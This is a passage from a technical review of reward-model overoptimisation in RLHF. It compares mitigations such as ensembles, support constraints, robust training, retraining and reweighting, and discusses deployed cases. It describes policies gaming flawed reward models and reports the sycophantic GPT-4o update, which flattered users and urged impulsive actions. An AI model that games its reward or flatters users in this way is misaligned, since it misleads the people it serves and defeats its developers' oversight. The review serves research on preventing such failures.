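The KL penalty measures distance from the starting model, so it tests only indirectly whether text is unfamiliar to the reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the penalty does not address distribution shift when the preference comparisons come from another source, as they generally do. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence instead. That may prevent more damage, but it still measures distance from a reference policy rather than from the comparison data.

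The problem is clearest with unfamiliar prompts, because the responses, like the Welsh answers, can fall outside the reward model's training data even before RLHF changes the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that such prompts often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, so Nvidia's developers used only prompts from the reward model's preference data. They also found that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unusual responses from the policy better.

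This is a useful account from a working project, and it concerns the reward model's data rather than the starting model. Their one figure on prompt selection is weaker evidence. Leaving mathematics prompts in the mix lowered the score on a competition benchmark by 2%, but a reward model trained on preferences may score mathematics poorly however many examples it has seen.

### Ensembles

Another approach is to look for scores that deserve less trust. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models on the same comparisons and combined their scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ in three ways:

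$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and another 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 1.5 and 3.0. The second response has the higher mean, 1.2 against 1.0, because one model gave it 3.0. Worst-case scoring ranks the first response higher, by 0.9 to 0.4, and so does variance-penalised scoring with $\lambda=0.5$, by 1.00 to 0.72.

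The set-up followed Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and smaller proxies. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in the random initialisation of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. In one version, the team flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

With best-of-$n$ sampling, gold reward eventually declined under mean scoring when the labels were noisy, but never under worst-case or variance-penalised scoring, even at 12,500 samples. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, worst-case and variance-penalised scoring reduced the decline, but removing it also took a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient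 of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and this considerably lowered final gold reward.

The ensembles' success is evidence about errors in scores that the comparisons did not determine. All five members learned from the same comparisons, so a disagreement between them marks such a score. These disagreements are expected on text missing from the data, so the result supports distribution shift. But the ensembles helped most when many comparisons were mislabelled, and the text of those comparisons is in the data. The ensembles probably also removed some ordinary fitting error, which is spread over common and rare responses alike.

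Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula. Imagine an adversary who may replace the members' spread of scores with a worse one, at a price of $\beta$ per nat of KL divergence from the original. The lowest value that the adversary can reach is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big).$$

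The formula approaches the mean score when $\beta$ is very large and the worst case when $\beta$ is very small. If the scores follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is variance-penalised scoring with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

By default, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's penalty coefficient equal to the policy's KL penalty coefficient, though they say the two need not be equal. With Coste and colleagues' coefficient of 0.01, $\lambda$ would be 50, a hundred times the value that worked best in their best-of-$n$ tests. The adversary can only reweight the scores that members gave, so $\tilde r$ never drops below the lowest of them. If every member overrates a response, none of the three rules will correct it.

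### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found many such errors. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times to get 25 reward models per task and size. People made the comparisons for two of the three tasks. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation below one percentage point.

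The reward models agreed much less about which response was best. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16, they chose differently more than half the time. During reinforcement learning, agreement on how to rank the policy's responses fell further, especially under a weak KL penalty. When models that were equally good on familiar text start to contradict each other, some of them must be wrong. This supports the claim that accuracy falls as the policy moves away from familiar text, but some of the disagreement may again arise because the policy's responses become more similar to each other.

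Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than those that differed only in fine-tuning. With best-of-$n$ sampling on Reddit summaries, the win rate over the supervised model was 90% for ensembles with different pretraining, 87.3% for those that differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% for a single reward model. Reinforcement learning still produced declines in quality, most often with single reward models and least often with the more diverse ensembles. The declines were more common when PaLM 2 rated the outputs than when a larger T5 model did. Unlike PaLM 2, the T5 model had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble. These results are less favourable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues, whose labels came from a gold model.

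The team then looked for habits that the policies had picked up in spite of the ensemble:

- On the chat task, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8% in the comparison data to roughly 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the post (gaps allowed) doubled too.
- On a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and dropped their numbers.

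Every member rewarded these habits, so averaging could not stop them.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to extrapolation. Ensembles give useful warnings near the boundary between good and bad responses but are overconfident far from the training data, where all members may err in the same direction. This explanation fits the summaries, because the preferred ones in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, and the policy's were far longer than either. It fits the lists less well. The chat reward models were trained on about 22,000 comparisons, in which some 3,500 responses were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Because a reward model scores each answer separately, a list is no further from its training data when half of the policy's answers are lists than when 8% are. Unless the later lists were of an unusual kind,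 the ensemble members had all learned a mistaken preference about familiar text.

Models with the same data and architecture may therefore share errors because they extrapolate alike or because they learned the same wrong rule from the same labels. The scores alone are not enough to tell which has happened, or whether there is an error at all. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this by substitution. If five reward models all give a response 2 points, the response may be worth 2 points, or it may be worth 0 and all five may be 2 points too generous. The scores and the disagreement between models are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires an outside check, such as new human labels.

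Adding members helps little when errors overlap. If each of $J$ members has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the variance of the mean's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With $\rho=0.5$, five members reduce the variance to $0.6\sigma^2$ and infinitely many reduce it to $0.5\sigma^2$. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper bound on how much the best of $K$ responses is overrated on average. The bound grows with the square root of this variance times $\log K$, so even an infinite ensemble would lower it by only 29%, and increasing $K$ could soon cancel that reduction.

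### Excluding unsupported tokens

The intervention by Dai and colleagues most closely matches the prediction at the start of this section. Their method trains the policy to avoid unsupported tokens, which are tokens that are very improbable in the comparison data. In their measurements, these tokens were associated with lower accuracy.

PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward a partly written response will eventually earn. Let $s$ be the prompt and the text so far, $a$ the next token and $s'$ the text with that token added. The value of choosing $a$ normally satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value now equals the immediate reward plus the expected value later. Dai and colleagues change the equation for unsupported tokens:

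$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases} r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if the comparison data support } a \text{ after } s,\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest total that any response could earn.

Suppose that at some point in an answer the policy chooses a supported token worth 2 points 90% of the time and an unsupported token 10% of the time, and that $Q_{\min}$ is −10. The average value at that point is 0.8. The supported token is 1.2 above average and becomes more probable, while the unsupported one is 10.8 below and becomes much less probable. Earlier tokens that lead to this point also lose value, so the policy learns to avoid points where it tends to choose unsupported tokens. Once it stops choosing them, the value returns to 2 and the method no longer affects how it ranks familiar responses.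 A KL penalty or a worst-case ensemble, by contrast, keeps changing the reward for familiar text.

Dai and colleagues prove that in the ideal case the policy keeps improving until it has the highest reward-model score of all policies that use only supported tokens. If the reward model overrates something that familiar tokens can express, the method will exploit that error. The experiment is therefore a fair test of what causes the decline, which should disappear if the cause is distribution shift and remain if it is misspecification.

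With the new method, gold reward rose throughout training for proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. It ended higher than under any of five alternatives: plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, two four-member ensembles (worst-case and variance-penalised) and a method that caps the proxy reward. Under most of these, gold reward rose and then fell. Unsupported tokens became more common as the other methods overoptimised, but stayed rare under the new one. The capped method held the proxy reward near its limit while gold reward kept changing, so a steady proxy score does not guarantee steady quality.

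In the most informative comparison, the new method kept gold reward rising at KL divergences where it had already begun to fall for policies trained with a KL penalty. Distance from the reward model's data is a much more plausible cause of that decline than distance from the starting model, which was evidently not responsible in this experiment.

These results support only a limited conclusion. The labels came from a gold model, so they leave out human biases, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-trained reward model. The method may also work partly by restraining length, since longer answers are more likely to contain an unsupported token. A reward model that overrated long answers would then do less harm, even if it made the same mistake on short, familiar text. The rule also applies to each token separately, so it would probably not stop the spread of lists, whose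 tokens are all common.

### Training for the worst plausible reward

The support constraint did less well in a later benchmark. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Wang, Liu and Blanchet, compares it with ensembles, plain reinforcement learning and two forms of robust training. Robust training assumes that the true rewards are near the reward model's scores and trains the model for the worst case. For each prompt, an imaginary adversary can change the scores of the possible responses by a total of at most $\delta$ points.

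In the standard version, developers look for the policy whose average reward is highest after the adversary has done its worst. The adversary's best move is to take all $\delta$ points from the response that the policy writes most often. With $\hat r_i$ the reward model's score for response $i$ and $\pi_i$ its probability, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i.$$

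The penalty depends only on the largest probability, whichever response has it. For example, if three responses have scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, and $\delta$ is 0.5, the solution gives the top two responses 50% each, although the reward model scores the first one higher.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet replace the worst reward with the worst regret, the gap between the policy and the best policy that someone could have chosen knowing the true rewards. A change that hurts every policy equally no longer matters. The problem becomes

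$$\min_\pi\;\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i,$$

and in the example the answer is 70%, 30% and 0%. The policy still hedges, but it leans towards the response with the higher score. In training, this takes the form of a bonus for sampled responses that score well and have low probability under the current policy. The size of $\delta$ grows with the KL divergence from the starting model, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable with distance.

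They tested these methods on a Qwen policy with 0.5 billion parameters, averaging over five runs. Rewards are gains over the starting model:

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at the peak | KL divergence at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble, variance-penalised | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
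| Support constraint | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Standard robust training | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Regret-based robust training | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

Standard robust training, the ensembles and the support constraint all peaked well below plain PPO. These results conflict with the findings of Coste and colleagues and of Dai and colleagues less than they seem to, because a peak measures the policy's best quality, while those researchers were mainly concerned with whether quality fell afterwards. A conservative method can peak lower but also decline more gradually. The reward model here was also a DeBERTa network, which does not predict text token by token, so the support constraint cannot have had the next-token layer that Dai and colleagues built into theirs.

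Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that the regret-based method does at least as well as standard robust training when the reward model ranks every response correctly, whatever the exact scores. But if the ranking were correct, better responses would always score higher, so the covariance between score and quality could never turn negative and the ideal KL-penalised policy would not overoptimise at all. The theorem therefore covers the case in which the reward model's errors do least harm. This makes the method's good benchmark result an empirical finding, and it was helped by access to the gold model, which the team used on a small pilot sample to set the initial $\delta$ and on validation prompts to tune other settings.

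Neither form of robust training provides much evidence about unfamiliar text as such. For a given prompt, the adversary can alter the score of a response common in the comparison data as freely as the score of one absent from it, and the regret bonus actually favours responses that the policy seldom writes. The standard version's poor results are a sign of excessive caution, which would lower quality under either explanation. The more useful comparison in the table is between the two robust methods at their peaks. They had almost the same KL divergence and proxy reward, but one had gained nearly twice as much gold reward. Two policies can therefore be equally far from the starting model and score equally well on the reward model while one writes much better text.

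## Experiments that update the reward model

Developers can also let the policy change and update the reward model to match. If unfamiliar text causes the decline, a reward model that stays accurate on the policy's current text should allow longer training. The obvious way to keep it accurate is to collect human feedback on the new text.

### Fresh labels

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeatedly updated their reward models at Anthropic, using models of 52 billion parameters. The reward models had become less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of comparisons between high-scoring responses. They therefore trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed these comparisons with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy.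 They then repeated the process. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses more alike, they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once. Variety matters because if both responses in a pair open with an apology, the crowdworker's choice gives no information about whether apologising is good.

The policies trained this way were better, but their training also used about 20% more data and improved settings. The team therefore ran a controlled experiment with two datasets of equal size. One held about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. In the other, a third of the comparisons came from early models, a third from best-of-$n$ selections and a third from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed dataset.

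This is good evidence that comparisons of text similar to the policy's current output are more useful than other comparisons. The evidence that they repair errors on unfamiliar text is weaker, since comparing better responses may also teach a reward model finer distinctions. Crowdworkers supplied both the labels and the evaluations, so the experiment could not reveal a bias they shared.

The final reward model, trained on all the data, was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from the early models, 70% of those from the selections and 67% of those from RLHF policies. It had trained on all three kinds, so most of the drop is probably due to harder pairs.

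New labels also have to cover what the policy needs to learn. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range found in the comparisons, which suggested a need for more data there, but more comparisons of the same kind would have contained little about what a good refusal looks like, because crowdworkers had been picking the *more harmful* response in each pair to expose weaknesses. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

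### What repeated rounds should add, and what they did add

Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit of retraining. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ (the square root of the KL divergence) in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same curve, the total gain in gold reward is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

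Retraining therefore adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gain. With invented coefficients of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, a single round peaks at a distance of 2.7, with a gain of 1.36 standard deviations. Covering the same distance in two rounds would add 0.94 to that gain, and covering it in four would add 1.88. If each round instead ran to its own peak, four rounds would produce four times the gain of one.

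The estimate assumes that distances add up from round to round and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. The second assumption is close to the distribution-shift explanation, because it means that a retrained reward model is as reliable around the current policy as the first one was around the starting model. If the retrained model kept the old errors, the policy would continue down the old curve instead of starting a new one.

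The formula also cannot hold for very many rounds. Because $\log k$ grows without limit, the formula predicts unlimited gold reward at any distance, given enough rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test the estimate, and they expect the law to break down when rounds become too short. Retraining does not change the $\alpha$ term, so it does not reduce the ordinary noise that makes part of every gain in proxy reward illusory.

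Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and the team trained a new reward model and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. The team used eight random seeds for most methods.

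The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. The improvements shrank over time, and for most methods they were small after the third round. Every method still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but by the fourth round it also gave the reward model four times as much data. Training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons is a better test of whether fresh data helps, because it keeps the amount of data the same. This version did not quite match pooling, but it did much better than the first round and avoided the collapse. The improvement must therefore come from which responses the gold model had labelled.

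Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. The mismatch shrank until the policy's responses closely resembled those in the comparisons, then grew as the KL divergence rose further. It grew fastest in the first round. This is the pattern expected from distribution shift, but the measure is limited because two reward models can have identical score distributions and still disagree about every response.

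The results don't settle whether Gao and colleagues' formula is right. In the most successful version, each round restarted from the supervised model, so distances did not accumulate across rounds. The version closest to the formula's setup continued from the previous round's policy, and it did worst, with average gold reward no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. But each round ran for a fixed number of steps, well past the point where a developer would have stopped, and the policy's responses had lost much of their variety. PPO learns by comparing the scores of different responses, so a policy that writes similar responses every time learns little even from an accurate reward model. Starting each round from a blend of the previous policy and that policy's starting point helped on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

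In this experiment the gold model is right by definition, so new labels always correct the reward model, but labels from people who share a bias would not always do so.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues put into practice the reweighting that their theory suggests, which needs no new responses or labels. Each old comparison counts in proportion to how much likelier the current policy is to write that pair than the starting model was. If $\ell$ is the reward model's loss on a comparison between a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, then

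$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs from }\pi}[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs from }\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w\,\ell],\qquad w=\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

The labeller's probability of preferring $y_w$ cancels out of the weight, because it depends on the two responses and not on which model wrote them.

For example, suppose 90% of the starting model's answers are short and 10% are long, while the current policy's answers are half short and half long. Out of 1,000 old comparisons, about 810 have two short answers, 180 have one of each and 10 have two long ones. Each comparison gets a weight of 0.31, 2.8 or 25, respectively. The ten pairs of long answers now count as much in total as the 810 pairs of short ones, so a reward model that had learned mostly from short answers has to learn which long answers are better.

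The example also shows a drawback of weighting. When ten comparisons carry a quarter of the total weight, a few unusual labels can change the result. The 1,000 comparisons are worth about 130 equally weighted ones by the standard formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares), even though the KL divergence is only half a nat.

The method works in stages. After PPO has trained the policy on 100,000 samples, the team computes each old response's probability under the new policy and under the starting model, refits the reward model using weights based on these two probabilities, and resumes PPO from the current policy. The KL penalty now measures distance from that policy, because the refitted reward model should be accurate near it.

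In one toy problem, the "responses" are points on a plane, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, too small to represent the true reward. As the policy moved, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own samples fell quickly, and true reward rose and then declined. Refitting the reward model on the old data with new weights restored its accuracy near the current policy, and after three stages the policy was close to the best possible one. Since only the weights on the data changed, the experiment isolates the effect of distribution shift. This is a favorable case, though, because a plane is much easier to cover with samples than the space of possible texts.

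For the language-model experiments, the starting model wrote about 278,000 pairs and a gold model labelled them. The gold model also judged the results against reference responses:

| Task and policy | Starting model | Ordinary training | Three reweighted stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
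| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and small for chat. With GPT-4.1 nano instead of the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate of Pythia 1B's summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a longer run, a fourth stage still improved the results, but a fifth added only half a point.

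In principle this is the cleanest test of distribution shift available for language models, since the labels and responses stay the same. The trouble is that the KL penalty's reference moves as well. Ackermann and colleagues separated the two changes in a single run of each version with Pythia 1B:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with its critic and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
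| PPO with the reference moved, old reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points that the two-stage method gained. Refitting the reward model added the other 1.1 points, which is less than the variation between random seeds in the main experiment. Moving the reference also produced large gains in the previous section's reference-reset experiments, which used no reweighting.

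The small contribution is less surprising given how the weights were computed. To control the variance, the team capped each raw weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001, so no comparison could count for more than 1.0023 times as much as usual. Even a pair that the current policy is $e^{100}$ times less likely to generate than the starting model kept about 90% of its weight. With powers between 0.001 and 0.03, win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.3% with no trend, all above ordinary PPO's 64.4%. If the correction were responsible for most of this improvement, changing its strength should have affected the win rate more.

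Refitting the reward model more often than every 100,000 samples also made the results worse, although in theory it should be refit after every update. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that PPO's critic needs time to adjust after each change of reward. They may be right, but the language-model results are still better evidence for moving the reference than for the explanation that inspired the method. The method also requires the probability of each response under the model that generated it, so it cannot use comparisons of text from people or unknown models.

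Huang and colleagues also update the reward model without new labels, at every training step. Their reward model takes the policy's internal representations of each response as an additional input, and is trained on pairs of the responses it scored highest and lowest. The updates change only a small added component and the scoring layer. The method raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 points on a chat benchmark and by 6.3 points on summaries. Labels that come from the reward model itself cannot correct it when it scores a bad response highest, so any benefit must come from the policy's representations or from the way the extra training spreads out the scores.

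### Training on known mistakes

A reward model can also learn from responses it is known to overrate. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for responses that one reward model scored highly and a second scored very low. They paired each with an ordinary response that had an above-average score and marked the ordinary one as preferred. They then added about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer found such responses.

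Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with a conventional one, though their best quality was only slightly higher. The new reward model scored 84.0% on a standard benchmark, compared with 83.3% for the conventional one, so ordinary test accuracy barely reflected the large difference in robustness.

This agrees with the prediction that better scores on unusual text allow longer training. But every added pair ranks an ordinary response above a strange one, so the pairs may only teach the reward model to score strange text lower. That would have much the same effect as a penalty for leaving familiar text. Two other results are consistent with this interpretation. A rival method that drew its extra examples from responses to unrelated prompts was also fairly effective, and adding many more than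 1,000 of the discovered examples lowered quality, perhaps because they were too similar to one another.

Bukharin and colleagues also measured how often ordinary training produces such failures without a deliberate search. They trained a policy against an ordinary reward model for 150 steps, three times the number that gave the best results, and used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to check the reward model's scores. The standard criterion counts a pair of responses as a failure if the two models rank them in opposite orders. The stricter criterion requires a response that the reward model scores above the starting model's average and the gold model scores at least 1.96 standard deviations below that average. This training produced failures on 8.31% of training prompts by the standard criterion and 2.85% by the strict one, compared with 99% and 93% for the deliberate search.

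On new prompts, the strict rate after ordinary training was 1.34%. If gold scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.5% of the starting model's responses would have gold scores that low, and at most about half of those should have above-average proxy scores. The overtrained policy therefore produced severe failures hardly more often than the starting model might have. Bukharin and colleagues found that many of its responses were still good, with only minor quirks such as too much formatting.

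In a second experiment, the team trained policies for 240 steps against three leading reward models, and four human annotators judged about 50 pairs for each. After ordinary training, the annotators found failures in roughly 18% to 24% of cases, a higher rate than the gold model had found in the first experiment. That gold model was one of the three reward models, and the deliberate search succeeded against it 83% of the time according to the annotators, so the first experiment's figures may be too low.

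Even the higher figures suggest that extreme errors are much easier to find by searching than to reach by ordinary training. They are weaker evidence about overoptimisation in general, since average quality can fall without any single response being terrible. These runs were also short, and a policy trained as hard as the one that wrote the gymnastics summaries would surely fail more often.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that milder faults can spread to most of a policy's responses. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply to counselling patients, using a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. Quality on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69, then fell to 3.39, while the reward model's score kept rising. By the end of training, about 60% of replies on held-out prompts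 began with "Okay", and over 90% had at least one of 20 listed faults. In a parallel run on creative writing, nearly every story contained the word "galactic".

The team then retrained the counselling reward model on examples of these faults. They added 15,000 comparisons, each between a fault-free reply and one with a listed fault, to the original set of about 30,000. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only slightly, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A new policy trained against this reward model again improved and then got worse, mostly because of different faults.

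This result is less encouraging than that of Bukharin and colleagues, perhaps partly because of how the new pairs were made. Each preferred reply had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model. The new data therefore corrected the listed faults but reinforced any other mistaken preference the model already had. Labels from psychologists on the same replies might have worked better.

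Baldo and colleagues had more success keeping the reward model fixed and adjusting the reward during training. Every five steps, a separate language model checked recent replies for faults that seemed to be earning reward and wrote penalties for them. The benchmark score then peaked at 3.92 and averaged 3.84 late in training. The same language model also judged the benchmark, but the advantage was similar when a different model, Kimi K3, was the judge. The penalties can target a habit such as opening with "Okay", which is a fault only when most replies share it. A reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect this kind of fault. Showing the reward model the policy's earlier replies in the same conversation did not prevent the decline.

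## Cases from deployed products

A case from a deployed product can show that a fault reached users, but it seldom shows what caused the fault, because outsiders see the model's text but not the rewards used to train it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed complaints about eight developers' models in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* and concluded that user reports cannot isolate the training mechanism behind a habit.

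Faults unrelated to rewards can also produce symptoms that look like those of a badly trained policy, as happened in two cases. Users of GPT-5-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, saw answers switch language mid-sentence. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* attributes this to a bug in constrained sampling, a technique that limits which tokens a model may choose. The bug made the token sequence "out-of-distribution for the model", which here means unlike the text that the model had learned to continue. InfoQ (2025) reported that Anthropic traced corrupted output from its Claude models in August and September 2025 to misconfigured servers.

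Developers can look further, because they can check which outputs earned which rewards.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that began after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem especially alarming at the time, since the words appeared in metaphors and a single "little goblin" could even be charming.

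Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that most came from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

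The system prompt explained part of this. To find the rest of the explanation, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets, compared with the roughly half expected if the words had no effect on the reward.

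The company does not report the size of the preference, but it need not have been large. By the tilt formula, a rare word becomes 175% more common if it adds about $\beta$ to the reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that is a tenth of a point, and labellers whose choices matched such scores would pick the creature version only 52.5% of the time. If the word started out in one response in a thousand, the KL divergence would rise by about 0.001 nats, so nobody would notice the change in that figure. (GPT-5.1 differed from its predecessor in many other ways, so this is only a guide to scale.)

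OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins also rose in samples without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. A likely reason is that one network writes all the responses and the system prompt is only part of its input. Training that raises the score of "goblin" after one prompt changes weights that also produce the scores after other prompts. If the word's score rises by the same amount everywhere, the softmax multiplies its odds by the same factor everywhere. A word that went from 3% to 9% of Nerdy responses might then go from 0.04% to about 0.12% of the others.

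Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a habit spreads like this. They fine-tuned two small open models on four habits, including mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how much the model's representation of each prompt differed from its default, with no added system prompt. The greater the difference, the more the habit stayed with the prompt it was learned under (correlation 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other). Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely.

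In a further test, Zhao and colleagues first used unrelated web text to train a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would by default. Flattery that the model then learned under the playful prompt spread much further to other prompts. The gap between its rate under the playful prompt and its average rate under others fell from 26.0 percentage points to 5.6. For goblins, the gap fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. These tests used supervised fine-tuning, so they are indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues measured spread by the difference between rates, whereas OpenAI compared proportional increases. Measured by difference, ChatGPT's goblins hardly spread, because most of them appeared under the Nerdy personality.

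The habit outlasted the personality because developers reuse model outputs as training data. The reward made creature words more common in the responses sampled during training, some of those responses went into the supervised fine-tuning data for later models, and those models learned the words by imitation. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The data also contained raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A KL penalty can't prevent the habit in the next round of reinforcement learning, because the starting model already has it.

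OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and the use of creature words dropped. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, but it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered creature words out of its training data, and added an instruction against them to Codex, its coding agent.

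### Which explanation fits the goblins

Reward misspecification fits this case better than out-of-distribution generation. The words were fluent English, the model had used them before, and the reward favoured answers containing them over other answers to the same task. The audit differs from the ideal test only in using outputs from during training, when the policy may already have changed, rather than from the starting model. However, one goblin metaphor is hardly strange text at any stage.

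Two features of the case look more like distribution shift. One is that a rare expression became common, but misspecification alone can cause that, as in Gans's three-response example. The other is that the words appeared under prompts where the Nerdy reward had never scored anything. This was certainly a shift, but it concerns how the policy generalised, since the reward could not have overrated responses it never scored.

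OpenAI also does not say how it built the Nerdy reward. If a general-purpose language model graded responses against a description of the personality, there is no clear answer to whether those responses were out of distribution for that model, as with the rubric judges described earlier.

It is unclear whether the reward was wrong for many individual responses. A user who asked for a playful, nerdy persona might well prefer the answer that mentioned a goblin. Much of the problem was the repetition, as with the repeated apologies described earlier.

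### Users' reactions as a reward

OpenAI's other well-known case involves feedback from users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and the company changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

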